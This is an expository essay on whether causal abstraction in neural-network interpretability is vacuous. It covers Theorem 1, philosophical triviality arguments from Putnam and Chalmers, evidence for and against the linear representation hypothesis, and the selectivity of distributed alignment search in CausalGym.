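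In the main language-model experiments, the training and test data shared names but no sentences. The second failure occurred when Sutter and colleagues tested with completely different names and could no longer align the algorithm with the untrained 410M model. For the fully trained model, the RevNet still scored perfectly and the linear map reasonably well. In their discussion section, they mention the failure without specifying that it occurred in the untrained model, which makes it sound more general than it is.

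A plausible explanation is that an untrained model has no mechanism for copying a name from the text to the output. The map then has to learn which hidden states make each name in its training data more probable, and it can't do this for names outside that data. A trained model already has a copying mechanism, so the map only needs to redirect it.

Whether the learned maps generalise to unseen data, as Sutter and colleagues say they do, depends on what is new in the test:

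| Algorithm | Network | New in the test | IIA with a RevNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality relations | Trained | All item vectors | Near-perfect |
| Equality relations | Untrained | All item vectors | Above 80% at best |
| First item | Trained | All item vectors | About 50% |
| Name order | Trained 410M | Sentences | Near-perfect |
| Name order | Untrained 410M | Sentences | Near-perfect |
| Name order | Trained 410M | Sentences and names | Perfect |
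| Name order | Untrained 410M | Sentences and names | Low |

In the equality tests, every test vector is new but comes from the same range as the training vectors, so these tests have no equivalent of the disjoint names. The 80% accuracy on an untrained network may therefore also depend on the test inputs resembling the training inputs.

### Why an untrained network can pass

Theorem 1 doesn't cover untrained models, and Sutter and colleagues give no proof for them. Untrained models can pass, probably because a network's wrong answers make a lookup map fail only on swaps between an input and itself, though this explanation is an inference beyond the paper.

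For example, if the AND network's threshold were 2.5 instead of 1.8, it would output False on every input, but the same lookup map would still succeed on 15 of the 16 swaps. The other pairs only require that some hidden state produces each answer, which a network with random weights can easily satisfy.

Random tests often pair two sentences with the same name order, though they rarely pair a sentence with itself. If the swapped coordinates held only the name order, swapping them between two such sentences would leave the hidden state unchanged. An untrained model would then give its usual answer, which is correct about half the time. If half the test pairs share a name order, IIA could not exceed about 75%. The untrained Pythia models scored 100%, so the coordinates assigned to the name order must also have held other information about the source sentence.

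## Does it follow that every network implements every algorithm?

If "this network implements that algorithm" means only that some alignment map makes every swap succeed, then Theorem 1 implies that almost any network that solves a task implements every algorithm for it. Philosophers have argued about a similar claim about rocks and walls since the 1980s. Their replies suggest restrictions that could block the conclusion, although each has a drawback.

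### Rocks, walls and loose mappings

Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that any ordinary physical object runs every finite-state automaton, a simple kind of program with a finite list of states and a rule for which state comes next. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) sets out Putnam's construction. Take an automaton that alternates between states A and B, and a rock between 12:00 and 12:07. Outside influences keep changing the rock slightly, so it never returns to the same total physical state. Let $s_1$ be the range of states it passes through in the first minute, $s_2$ the range in the second, and so on up to $s_7$.

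We can define physical state $a$ as "$s_1$ or $s_3$ or $s_5$ or $s_7$" and $b$ as "$s_2$ or $s_4$ or $s_6$". The rock then goes through $a, b, a, b, a, b, a$ while the automaton goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A. We can make the rock run a different automaton just by grouping the same seven states differently.

John Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him, on a suitable interpretation, runs the word processor WordStar. Both are arguments against the idea that having a mind is a matter of running the right program, because a rock would then have a mind too.

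They rely on the simple mapping account, on which an object runs a program if some mapping pairs its physical states with the program's states so that the transitions match. *Computation in Context* (2024) explains that the account is appealing because it needs only the familiar idea of a structure-preserving map and fits many kinds of computational model.

### Chalmers's reply

Chalmers objected that Putnam's mapping covers only a single run of the program, matched to what the rock happened to do in those seven minutes. A program also determines what would have happened from other states. If conditions around the rock had been different at 12:03, the rock might have gone from $a$ to something that is neither $a$ nor $b$. And if the automaton has states that never came up in that run, Putnam's construction doesn't match them to any state of the rock.

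Requiring the right counterfactual behaviour is not enough. Chalmers proved that an object implements every automaton that takes no input if it contains a clock, meaning a part that reliably goes through a sequence of states, and a dial that stays wherever someone sets it. The clock makes the transitions reliable, and the other dial positions provide spare physical states for the automaton states that the original run never reached.

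Inputs make this harder because the next state must depend on them. But if the object also records every input it receives, it enters a different state for every possible input history. We can then map each of these states to the state the automaton would be in after the same history. An object with a dial, this "input memory" and the right outputs therefore implements every automaton that gives those outputs.

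Chalmers illustrates this with two machines. One always outputs zero. The other checks whether its input is prime, then outputs zero either way. With a recorder and a dial attached, the simple machine counts as running the prime test.

Chalmers blamed this on treating each state as an undivided whole. He proposed using combinatorial state automata, in which a state is a list of components. Each component has its own rule for how its next value depends on the current values. To implement one of these automata, a physical system must have a distinct region for each component, and every combination of values must lead to the right next combination.

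This excludes rocks, and in practice it excludes recorders too, because each component would have to record the previous values of all the components. A system with three components would triple in size at every step, and after 100 steps it would be about $5 \times 10^{47}$ times as large. Chalmers thought that even this system shouldn't count. He suggested requiring a uniform causal mechanism behind each rule, but left the details open.

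Bishop's *Counterfactuals cannot count* disputes the appeal to counterfactuals. Chalmers himself mentions a related puzzle from Tim Maudlin. Disabling an idle part of a system changes some counterfactuals, but it seems odd that conscious experience should change with them. The puzzle matters less for interpretability, where researchers study how a network computes its answers and can run the counterfactual cases.

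### Why the reply doesn't stop Theorem 1

In their 2025 article on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues call Theorem 1 an even stronger triviality argument than Putnam's and Searle's. Its alignment maps already give the right counterfactual behaviour, because every swap tests a counterfactual and succeeds, even when several variables change at once.

The theorem's assumptions resemble Chalmers's devices. A network without collisions has a different hidden state for every input, which is what the input memory provided. The hidden states that no input produces serve as spare states, like the extra positions on the dial. Chalmers's recorders would have to grow impossibly large, but the layer can stay the same size because each coordinate is a real number and can identify the whole input.

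Theorem 1 is narrower than Putnam's claim about rocks because the network has to solve the task. It is closer to another of Putnam's claims, that any system with the right inputs and outputs implements any automaton with those inputs and outputs. In *Online Papers*, Godfrey-Smith summarises his 2009 article on similar arguments that a functional description of a mind either fits any complex system trivially or amounts to a description of behaviour. The corresponding worry in interpretability is that saying a network implements an algorithm adds almost nothing to saying that it gives the right answers.

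Chalmers's requirement of distinct regions would rule out the lookup maps behind Theorem 1. He warned that if "an arbitrary global mapping" could determine the value of each component, the structure he wanted would disappear. But the rotations in distributed alignment search are also global mappings.

Under Chalmers's rule, the two-unit network that needed a 45-degree rotation doesn't implement hierarchical equality, because neither relation has a unit of its own. Chalmers suspected that the rule was too strict and gave the example of virtual memory, where a program's variable can move between physical locations. Variables in trained networks usually seem to have no location of their own. A useful restriction would have to allow the rotation and exclude the lookup table.

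### Implementation relative to a class of translations

Geiger and colleagues include the choice of restriction in their definition of implementation. They call a bijection a "translation" if it re-expresses a system's state in new variables. Let $\mathcal{C}$ be the class of allowed translations, such as all linear ones or all bijections. A network implements an algorithm relative to $\mathcal{C}$ if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network after some translation in $\mathcal{C}$.

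If only linear translations are allowed, the AND network from earlier implements the algorithm that copies $a$ but not the roundabout XOR algorithm. It implements both if all bijections are allowed, so whether it implements the XOR algorithm depends on the choice of $\mathcal{C}$.

They give an example where the translation looks especially artificial. Let the four items $A_1, \dots, A_4$ be 0 or 1, and let XNOR be the gate that outputs 1 if its two inputs are equal and 0 if they aren't. The usual algorithm for hierarchical equality has three of these gates:

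$$B_1 = \mathrm{XNOR}(A_1, A_2), \qquad B_2 = \mathrm{XNOR}(A_3, A_4), \qquad C = \mathrm{XNOR}(B_1, B_2)$$

Another circuit also has two inner variables. $D_1$ is the left-hand equality, the same as $B_1$. A single gate computes $D_2$, the final answer, from all four items. The output $C$ copies $D_2$, and nothing in the circuit uses $D_1$. The circuit never computes the right-hand equality as a separate value.

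To translate this circuit into the usual algorithm, keep every variable except $D_2$, and replace $D_2$ with $B_2 = \mathrm{XNOR}(D_1, D_2)$:

| $D_1$ (left pair equal?) | $D_2$ (answer) | $B_1$ | $B_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

This works because the answer and the left-hand equality together determine the right-hand equality. For example, if the answer is yes and the left pair differs, the right pair must also differ. Each of the four combinations maps to a different combination, so the translation is a bijection. The same gate reverses it, since $D_2 = \mathrm{XNOR}(B_1, B_2)$.

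On the input (1, 0, 0, 1), both pairs differ and the answer is yes. The circuit has $D_1 = 0$, $D_2 = 1$ and $C = 1$. The translation keeps $B_1 = 0$ and $C = 1$, and gives $B_2 = \mathrm{XNOR}(0, 1) = 0$. The usual algorithm computes the same values for this input.

Interventions also translate, but they become more complicated. In the usual algorithm, setting $B_1$ to 1 on this input changes $C$ to 0. In the other circuit, setting $D_1$ to 1 would not change the output. The translated intervention therefore also replaces the gate for $D_2$ with $\mathrm{XNOR}(A_3, A_4)$. Now $D_2$ and $C$ are both 0, and the translation gives $B_1 = 1$, $B_2 = 0$ and $C = 0$, as it should. (Geiger and colleagues label this replacement as setting $B_1$ to 0, but it is the one for 1. To set $B_1$ to 0, $D_2$ has to be 1 exactly when items 3 and 4 differ.)

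Setting $B_2$ to 1 is simpler, because we only have to make $D_2$ copy $D_1$. We can also set both variables, in either order, with the same result. So the circuit implements hierarchical equality relative to all bijections.

Many people would say that it doesn't, because the circuit never compares the last two items by themselves until the experimenter installs a gate that does. Restricting the alignment map to linear functions would lead to the same conclusion. If two units of a network held $D_2$ and $D_1$, they would carry the same information as $c$ and $t$ in the earlier toy example, where no linear map could separate the two relations.

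### Control and explanation

Geiger and colleagues accept that the circuit implements the algorithm because they adopt the interventionist account of explanation, on which explaining an outcome means finding what makes a difference to it. We should be able to learn from a good explanation what would have happened if things had been different and how we could, in principle, control the outcome. The odd translation fully meets this standard. It matches every change to the algorithm with a change to the circuit that has the corresponding effect. The changes are also modular, so we can set one variable and leave the others alone.

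They also compare Theorem 1 with results people usually regard as informative. In 1970, Conant and Ashby argued that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system, and their result doesn't restrict the mapping between regulator and model either. The proof of Theorem 1 could likewise provide a method for controlling a network through the variables of any suitable algorithm.

The odd translation may lack explanatory value. If we only wanted to explain one fixed set of inputs and outputs, for one artifact at one time, Geiger and colleagues find it hard to see what more we could demand. But researchers almost always want more. They observe a small sample of behaviour and want to know what the system will do on other inputs, and they may want to predict the effect of further training. The tasks they care about also usually have no complete list of cases.

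Suppose a child succeeds at hierarchical equality when the first pair shows shapes and the second shows faces. We explain her success by saying that she compares each pair and then compares the results. If she can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow, we should expect her to succeed when arrows replace the faces, because she only has to check whether the directions match instead of whether the expressions match. If she fails, the inner variable represented sameness within a limited domain at best.

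A lookup map can't support predictions about new inputs, because its entries for old inputs don't determine its entries for new ones. Geiger and colleagues expect an algorithm to predict new behaviour only if its variables correspond to something "native to how the system works". They cite evidence that people and neural networks both tend to learn compact solutions. If so, a simple algorithm that fits how the network works is more likely to remain accurate on new inputs. They also mention an experiment in which variables found with linear maps helped predict a model's behaviour on altered versions of a task.

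### The case that the notion is empty

Sutter and colleagues instead conclude from the same theorem that causal abstraction is vacuous without an assumption about how networks encode information. If every network that solves a task implements every algorithm for it, finding that one of them implements hierarchical equality doesn't distinguish it from the others. At most we learn that it meets the theorem's conditions, which we could have checked without mentioning the algorithm.

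On this reading, earlier studies were informative because they relied on an assumption about how variables are encoded, often without stating it. In the 2021 experiments, the assumption was that each variable has its own neurons, and in distributed alignment search, it was that each has its own linear subspace. The apparent loss of the two equality relations in later layers was therefore a finding about linear encodings only.

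The appeal to control doesn't answer this objection. The theorem assumes that every possible answer has some hidden state that produces it, so anyone who can overwrite the whole hidden state can get any answer without using an algorithm. A lookup map labels these overwrites with the algorithm's variables, but it could label them equally well with a rival algorithm's variables. The experimenter's control over the output is therefore not evidence about how the network normally computes it.

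### Restricting the map by naturalness or content

One proposal is to allow only "natural" groupings of physical states, an idea that Geiger and colleagues attribute to Godfrey-Smith. Schiller, in *The Swapping Constraint*, retells Godfrey-Smith's example of a bucket of water that works as a vending machine. Each coin dropped in produces a unique pattern of ripples, which a device at the surface sorts into "nothing", "a Coke" or "a Coke and change". With enough freedom in the sorting, the bucket has the right states and outputs. Godfrey-Smith concluded that we must limit which physical states count as the same computational state.

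It is hard to say what makes a grouping natural, and Chalmers doubted that any objective distinction could do so. A rule that favoured individual neurons, which may look like the natural units of a network, would reject the rotations that work as alignment maps. Calling rotations natural as well would amount to assuming linear encoding.

Schiller instead proposes that two physical states count as the same computational state only if exchanging them would leave the system's organisation unchanged. The bucket fails this test because someone would have to readjust the device that sorts the ripples after an exchange. The test resembles an interchange intervention, so it is unlikely to help against Theorem 1. Whoever builds a lookup map chooses the result of every swap in advance, and the meaning of the network's outputs never changes.

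Another proposal is that a network implements hierarchical equality only if the part assigned to $B_1$ represents that the first two items are equal. Geiger and colleagues associate this approach with Shagrir, Sprevak and Rescorla. It needs a way to determine what hidden states represent without relying on the alignment map. Many philosophers hold that an internal state gets its content at least partly from its causal role. But the causal roles of a network's parts depend on how we divide the network, and the map makes that division. If content comes only from causal role, we can't use it to choose a map.

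Errors raise a further problem, because a state that represents something should be able to misrepresent it. Suppose a network treats one unequal pair as equal and gives the wrong answer. An algorithm with this exception built in would fit the network perfectly. To say that the network misrepresents the pair, we first need a reason to prefer the simpler algorithm without the exception, even though it fits less well.

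Rescorla, in *Computational Implementation* (2016), treats physical realization as a primitive concept that we can clarify without reducing it to other terms. He points out that most philosophically interesting concepts, such as cause and person, also resist reduction. He may be right, but this view by itself gives an experimenter no way to choose between two maps. Shagrir, in *Computation, implementation, cognition* (2012), argues that even theories designed to rule out universal implementation still allow one physical system to implement several automata at once.

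### Where the two sides differ

The two sides disagree partly about what "implements" should mean. Geiger and colleagues want a minimal notion of implementation and ask for more before they call an algorithm an explanation. Sutter and colleagues want the finding that an algorithm abstracts a network to be informative in itself. Both accept the theorem, and both think generalisation matters. If a researcher reports that a network implements an algorithm "relative to linear maps", both sides can agree on what she has found.

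The two groups differ more on what should justify the choice of maps. Sutter and colleagues look for an assumption about encoding that a researcher can defend before running the test. Without one, they see no principled way to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity. Geiger and colleagues expect the right restriction to vary between brains and artificial networks, and between tasks. They would judge a map by how well it predicts behaviour nobody has yet observed, so a complicated non-linear map could still be justified.

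Testing on ordinary held-out inputs is too weak for that purpose, since non-linear maps passed such tests even for an algorithm that the network hadn't been trained to use. Geiger and colleagues' proposal therefore depends on harder tests, such as new kinds of item or further training, where the rival algorithms might give different results.

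## Is there good reason to allow only linear maps?

Testing with linear maps ruled out the roundabout XOR algorithm for the AND network and identified the algorithm that Sutter and colleagues had trained a network to use. With more flexible maps, the competing algorithms passed too. The restriction to linear maps still needs a justification beyond these results, and researchers have offered three. The empirical one is that networks encode variables linearly. The mechanical one is that later layers apply linear operations to a hidden state, so they can easily use linearly encoded information. The statistical one is that a linear map has few free parameters and so can't overfit much.

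### What a linear map requires

According to the linear representation hypothesis, a network encodes the values of variables in linear subspaces of its hidden states. A linear subspace is a line, plane or higher-dimensional flat space through the origin. A rotation can align it with some of the coordinate axes.

The subspace can have more than one dimension. Suppose a network places the seven weekdays evenly around a circle in a plane, with Monday at (1, 0), Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday at (0.62, −0.78). Tuesday and Sunday have the same first coordinate, so swapping only that coordinate changes nothing, but swapping both turns Sunday into Tuesday. A rotation with an intervention size of 2 therefore isolates the weekday perfectly, even though the days lie on a curve. The map only has to specify which part of the hidden state holds the day, however the days are arranged inside that part.

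Some versions of the hypothesis also required each feature to have a single direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) argued against this requirement in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, using examples such as the circles that represent weekdays and months. Their result is not an objection to using rotations as alignment maps.

The linear representation hypothesis also has a weak version, that networks encode some variables linearly, and a strong version, that they encode all variables linearly. Only the strong version would justify excluding nonlinear maps.

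### Sequences stored by magnitude

*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) gives a counterexample to the strong version. The paper studies gated recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and keep a single hidden state. Gates control how much each new token changes each unit. The networks were trained to read up to nine random tokens from a set of 30 and then repeat them in order. At the end of the input, the hidden state had to contain the whole sequence, so Csordás and colleagues looked there for the token at each position.

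They began with a version of DAS that also learned which rotated coordinates belong to which position. When this failed on the smaller networks, they searched for pairs of adjacent tokens instead. The last row of the table shows a non-linear intervention that they designed after inspecting the gates. They counted an intervention as successful if the network then produced the whole intended sequence.

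| Units in the network | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without intervention | 0.95 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Linear, single tokens | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Linear, pairs of tokens | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "Onion" intervention | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

In the small networks, all the gates closed gradually and together, so each token entered the hidden state at a smaller scale than the one before. This is like storing the digits 3, 1 and 2 as the single number 3.12. Each digit has its own order of magnitude, but all three lie on the same line, so a linear swap has to replace all of them or none. Adding 0.1 × (7 − 1) changes the middle digit from 1 to 7 and gives 3.72. To read the digits in order, one subtracts the largest part, 3, which leaves 0.12, and then repeats the process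 with the next digit.

The networks do this with vectors. To replace the token at position $j$, the onion intervention computes

$$h' = h + s_j \odot (e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}})$$

where $h$ is the hidden state, $e_{\text{new}}$ and $e_{\text{old}}$ are learned vectors for the two tokens, $s_j$ is a learned scale for the position, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Without a learned rule for how the scale changes with position, accuracy in the 64-unit networks fell from 87% to 21%.

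The linear search probably didn't fail because of a fault in DAS, since DAS succeeded on networks of the same size that didn't receive their own outputs as inputs. The onion scheme depends on that feedback. After producing the first token, the network receives that token as input and can subtract it, which exposes the next. Csordás and colleagues found that even non-linear probes could not decode the whole sequence from the 64-unit networks' hidden states in one step.

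The onion scheme also uses fewer directions. It needs only 30, whereas a separate direction for each token at each position would require 30 × 9 = 270.

In the last two columns of the table, the onion intervention also works on the large networks, even though they have linear subspaces for each position. Csordás and colleagues suggest that those networks also close their gates in sequence, which a set of scales can imitate. So a successful non-linear intervention is not enough to show that the encoding is non-linear. The case for a non-linear encoding in the small networks also rests on the failed linear searches and the pattern in the gates.

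This is one simple task, and the scheme suits only sequences that a network recalls in a fixed order. Csordás and colleagues did not test transformers, but they point out that a large language model also has to fit many features into relatively few dimensions.

### Othello and the choice of variable

A second candidate came from a GPT model trained on the moves of Othello games. Li and colleagues (2023) reported a non-linear representation of the board. Later that year, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg reported a linear one in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*.

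A finding that a representation is linear and a finding that it is non-linear can both be correct if they concern different variables. Suppose a model of a board game stores $m$, which is 1 if a piece belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it doesn't, and $t$, which is 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. A linear map can isolate $m$. The colour of the piece, with 1 for black and −1 for white, is the product $m \times t$, which no linear function of $m$ and $t$ can give. A researcher who asks about colour would therefore call the representation non-linear, while one who asks about ownership would call it linear. If a linear search fails, the researcher may have chosen the wrong variable.

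### Circles and helices in language models

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) describes language models as representing numbers on a helix, a curve that circles an axis while moving steadily along it. Like a circle, a helix is curved but fits inside a linear subspace.

Feucht and colleagues found the circles in Llama-3.1-8B by training linear probes on plain addition. For each period $T$ from 1 to 150, the probes predicted the sine and cosine of $2\pi n/T$, where $n$ is the sum. The predictions were reliable for periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The numbers 14 and 24 share a position on the circle with period 10 but are on opposite sides of the circle with period 20.

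All six periods divide 100, so 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle. This would fit the earlier swaps in which Llama sometimes answered 114 instead of 14. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model may not represent the hundreds digit in calendar problems, where the sums are always small.

Sutter et al. cite Engels et al., Kantamneni and Tegmark, and the onion study as strong evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly. Geiger et al., in their article on computational explanation, instead describe the features Engels et al. found as multi-dimensional but linear. The second description is the relevant one for alignment maps, because a rotation can isolate a circle or a helix, though no linear map can isolate the onion.

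A circle may also play no part in the computation under study. Feucht and colleagues found the circle of months or weekdays at every layer at the token that names the starting month or day. At the last token, where the model does the addition, they couldn't reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22–25, although the answer had begun to appear by layer 18.

### Why the curves appear

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) traces these curves to patterns in text. How often two months occur near each other depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. Karkada and colleagues prove that this symmetry produces circles in word embeddings, which are vectors that simple models learn from how often words occur near each other.

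The four seasons give a small example. Suppose the normalised co-occurrence score is 4 for a season with itself, 1 for neighbouring seasons and 0 for opposite ones:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 4 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 4 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 & 1 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

Word embeddings capture the leading eigenvectors of such a matrix, which are its strongest patterns. Apart from a constant pattern, the strongest are (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1), both with eigenvalue 4. Using them as coordinates puts the seasons at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), evenly spaced on a circle. The remaining pattern, (1, −1, 1, −1), has eigenvalue 2 and adds a ripple to the circle by moving alternate seasons up and down.

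For the twelve months, the patterns are sines and cosines, and the lower-frequency ones are stronger. Historical years don't repeat, so they form an open, rippled curve. Karkada and colleagues found similar shapes in large language models, although their proofs cover only word embeddings.

The months still formed a circle after every co-occurrence of two months was deleted from the Wikipedia counts. Words such as "ski" and "beach" also follow the seasons, and their co-occurrences with the months are enough to recover the order. A network can therefore learn the circle from text in general, even if it doesn't use the circle for calendar arithmetic.

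The theory also explains why linear probes can read dates from a curve. The probe adds up sines of different frequencies, as a Fourier series does, to approximate the year. In the theory, the squared error falls roughly in proportion to $1/r$ for years and $1/\sqrt{r}$ for positions on a map, where $r$ is the number of components the probe uses. So an accurate linear probe for the year doesn't imply that the years lie along a straight line. Pushing a hidden state along the probe's direction would move the state off the curve.

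### Moving between values

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested whether leaving the curve matters. They gave Llama-3.1-8B questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, and recorded its hidden states in layer 28. They used a linear projection to reduce these states to 64 dimensions, averaged the states for each answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They also fitted a curve through the model's output probabilities.

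They then moved the hidden state from one answer to another in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line. Along the curve, probability shifted from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday, but along the straight line it jumped between days that aren't adjacent. This is unsurprising because the midpoint between opposite months on a perfect circle is the centre, which is equally far from all twelve.

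The distances in the table compare how far apart two answers are in the hidden states with how far apart they are in the model's outputs. Deviation measures how much the outputs differ from those the model produces without intervention.

| Task | Correlation of distances, curve | Correlation of distances, straight line | Deviation, curve | Deviation, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
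| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The reverse experiment searched for hidden states that move the outputs along their natural curve. In all four tasks, the paths through these states were closer to the hidden-state curve than to a straight line, although the match for ages was fairly weak ($R^2$ of 0.47, against 0.24 for the line).

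Wurgaft and colleagues present this as a challenge to steering methods that add a fixed vector to a hidden state. It isn't evidence against interchange interventions through a linear map, because these replace one natural value with another without passing through the points in between, and the curves here lie inside a 64-dimensional linear subspace.

### Using a linear test as evidence for linearity

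Geiger and colleagues write that no pretrained large language model is known to realise a causal variable non-linearly. The version of their article that makes this claim already cites Karkada and colleagues and Wurgaft and colleagues, and neither paper contradicts it. Feucht and colleagues, who isolated their variables with linear subspaces, do not contradict it either.

However, few researchers have used methods that could find such an example. Geiger and colleagues list studies of arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall, truthfulness, syntax and several other subjects, all of which assume that linear transformations will reveal any causal structure there is. Csordás and colleagues warn that the field is converging on methods that can find only linear solutions. Sutter and colleagues ask what we can learn about a hypothesis from methods that assume it.

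The circularity is only partial, because a linear search can fail. A search that succeeds on new inputs supports the weak hypothesis for that variable. But even many successes are little evidence about the variables that linear searches missed. A failure is ambiguous, because the network may lack the variable or encode it in a way that no rotation can isolate.

Csordás and colleagues could resolve this ambiguity because of the task they chose. A network that repeats 97% of sequences perfectly must have stored the tokens somewhere, so when the linear search scored zero, they knew it had missed them. The same inference fails for an intermediate variable such as $B_1$, because a network can solve hierarchical equality without computing it.

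### What later layers can read

The mechanical argument for linear maps is that a single unit can read a variable that lies along one direction. The unit computes a weighted sum of the incoming hidden state, so it responds only to the part of a change that lies along the direction of its weights. Geiger and colleagues report that neuroscientists often reason similarly, treating linear decodability as a rough sign that another part of the brain could use the information. Some neuroscientists, however, consider linear maps too permissive, and others find them needlessly restrictive.

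The argument only concerns what a network can read in a single step. In the board game example, no weighted sum gives the colour of a piece, but two ReLU units do:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(m + t) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-m - t)$$

This is 2 for a black piece and 0 for a white one. Llama's MLP blocks can compute more in one layer, because they multiply pairs of weighted sums (after passing one of each pair through a non-linear function). The onion networks apply a linear classifier to their hidden state at every step. They still recover nine tokens that no rotation can separate, because the state changes between steps.

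So linear encoding is convenient for a network but not necessary. Its convenience also doesn't show that the network uses what a linear map finds, since the map can select directions that don't affect any later layer.

### Does linear mean simple?

A linear map can have about as many parameters as a non-linear one, which weakens the statistical argument for allowing only linear maps. In the 64-unit onion networks, a rotation has 64 × 63 / 2 = 2,016 free parameters, and the search also had to learn which coordinates belong to which position. The non-linear onion intervention has 30 × 64 = 1,920 parameters for the token vectors and 256 for the scales, or 2,176 in total. It succeeds where the linear intervention fails, though it has the advantage of being given the old token as well as the new one.

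Even a linear map can have more free parameters than there are training examples in large language models, as the earlier parameter counts showed. Linear probes can also overfit. When Karkada and colleagues decoded historical years from word embeddings, the training error quickly vanished once the probe had as many components as there were training examples, while the error on years outside the training set peaked.

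Linearity does impose a limit that doesn't depend on the number of parameters, because the changes that swaps make to the hidden state must be additive. As the AND network showed, this can rule out an algorithm no matter how many examples a researcher trains the map on. The limit is tighter in a layer with two units than in one with thousands, where a search has many more directions to choose from.

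### Deciding case by case

Sutter and colleagues preferred the linear results on Pythia but could not justify that preference formally. It seems to rest on the premise that a good map should fail on a network that hasn't learned the task. That premise is reasonable, but it isn't part of causal abstraction, which requires only that the interventions match.

They advise deciding case by case. A researcher with reason to believe that a network encodes the variables of interest linearly may restrict the map to linear functions. Otherwise, she may have to weigh the map's accuracy against its complexity. To avoid the circularity, she has to base her belief in linear encoding on something other than the score of the linear map she is trying to justify.

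Feucht and colleagues provide an example of such evidence. They used probes trained only on plain addition to alter Llama's hidden states on calendar questions. For "four months after March", the sum is 3 + 4 = 7 and the answer is July. Setting the circles to the positions for 6 should change the answer to June, and such interventions generally moved probability to the predicted answer for months, weekdays and hours. However, they had to make the circles ten times larger than normal, and they acknowledge that these features alone may not fully override the rest of the model's computation.

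## Can a linear map also pass for the wrong reason?

Distributed alignment search trains a rotation to produce the algorithm's answers. The rotation can't act as the lookup table behind Theorem 1, but the search sometimes still gets those answers from a network that doesn't use the algorithm, or through a part of the network that plays no role in ordinary runs.

### Untrained networks and arbitrary labels

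Geiger and colleagues found that DAS could raise IIA even in untrained networks if the hidden layer was wide enough, which was an early sign of the problem.

Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, measured the effect on trained language models. Their benchmark has 29 grammar tasks built from pairs of sentence openings. For example, a model should continue "The author near the senators" with "is" and "The authors near the senators" with "are". The two openings differ in one word, and the swap replaces a single direction $a$, a vector of length 1:

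$$h' = h_b + \big(a \cdot h_s - a \cdot h_b\big)\,a$$

DAS trains $a$ to make the model give the source's continuation. Arora and colleagues compared it with several simpler methods. A linear probe supplies the direction that best separates singular from plural subjects, and "difference in means" subtracts the average hidden state of one class from that of the other. Neither uses the model's output. Each method had 400 training examples and 100 separate test examples per task.

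Their score is a log odds-ratio instead of IIA:

$$\log\left(\frac{p(y_b)}{p(y_s)} \cdot \frac{p'(y_s)}{p'(y_b)}\right)$$

Here $y_b$ and $y_s$ are the correct continuations for the base and the source, and $p$ and $p'$ are the model's probabilities before and after the swap. A swap with no effect scores 0. If the model gives "is" 90% and "are" 10% before the swap, and "is" 10% and "are" 90% afterwards, the score is $\ln(9 \times 9) = 4.4$. Arora and colleagues took the score at the best position in each layer and averaged these scores over the layers.

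The control task keeps the two classes of sentence but replaces the continuations with "dog" and "give". In a task about gender, for example, "dog" replaces "he" and "give" replaces "she". Nothing in English grammar connects these words to gender, so a high score on the control shows what the search can force the model to do. The method's selectivity is its score on the real task minus its score on the control.

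| Pythia model | DAS | Probe | Difference in means | DAS, selectivity | Probe, selectivity | Difference in means, selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 3.94 | 1.16 | 1.04 | 1.84 | 1.38 | 1.24 |
| 160M | 7.93 | 3.13 | 2.23 | 2.93 | 3.27 | 2.34 |
| 410M | 10.24 | 3.69 | 3.22 | 3.96 | 4.20 | 3.33 |
| 1B | 10.74 | 3.66 | 3.17 | 3.34 | 4.24 | 3.09 |
| 6.9B | 9.95 | 3.42 | 2.91 | 2.48 | 3.79 | 2.85 |

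A random direction never scored above 0.05 on the real tasks, so DAS needs its training to get these results. But in the 6.9B model, the correction removes three-quarters of DAS's score and none of the probe's. In models with 160M parameters or more, the probe is more selective than DAS.

The difference comes from what each method trains on. Relabelling leaves the classes unchanged, so the probe should find the same direction as before, and that direction doesn't favour "dog" over "give". DAS trains a new direction for the new words. The DAS directions also worked on held-out examples, so testing on such examples doesn't expose the problem.

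The correction changes the output words but keeps the division of the sentences into classes, so it can't show whether DAS would also succeed with an arbitrary division, which is what control tasks test for probes. It also gives only an average for a method and doesn't identify which part of a particular learned direction the model uses.

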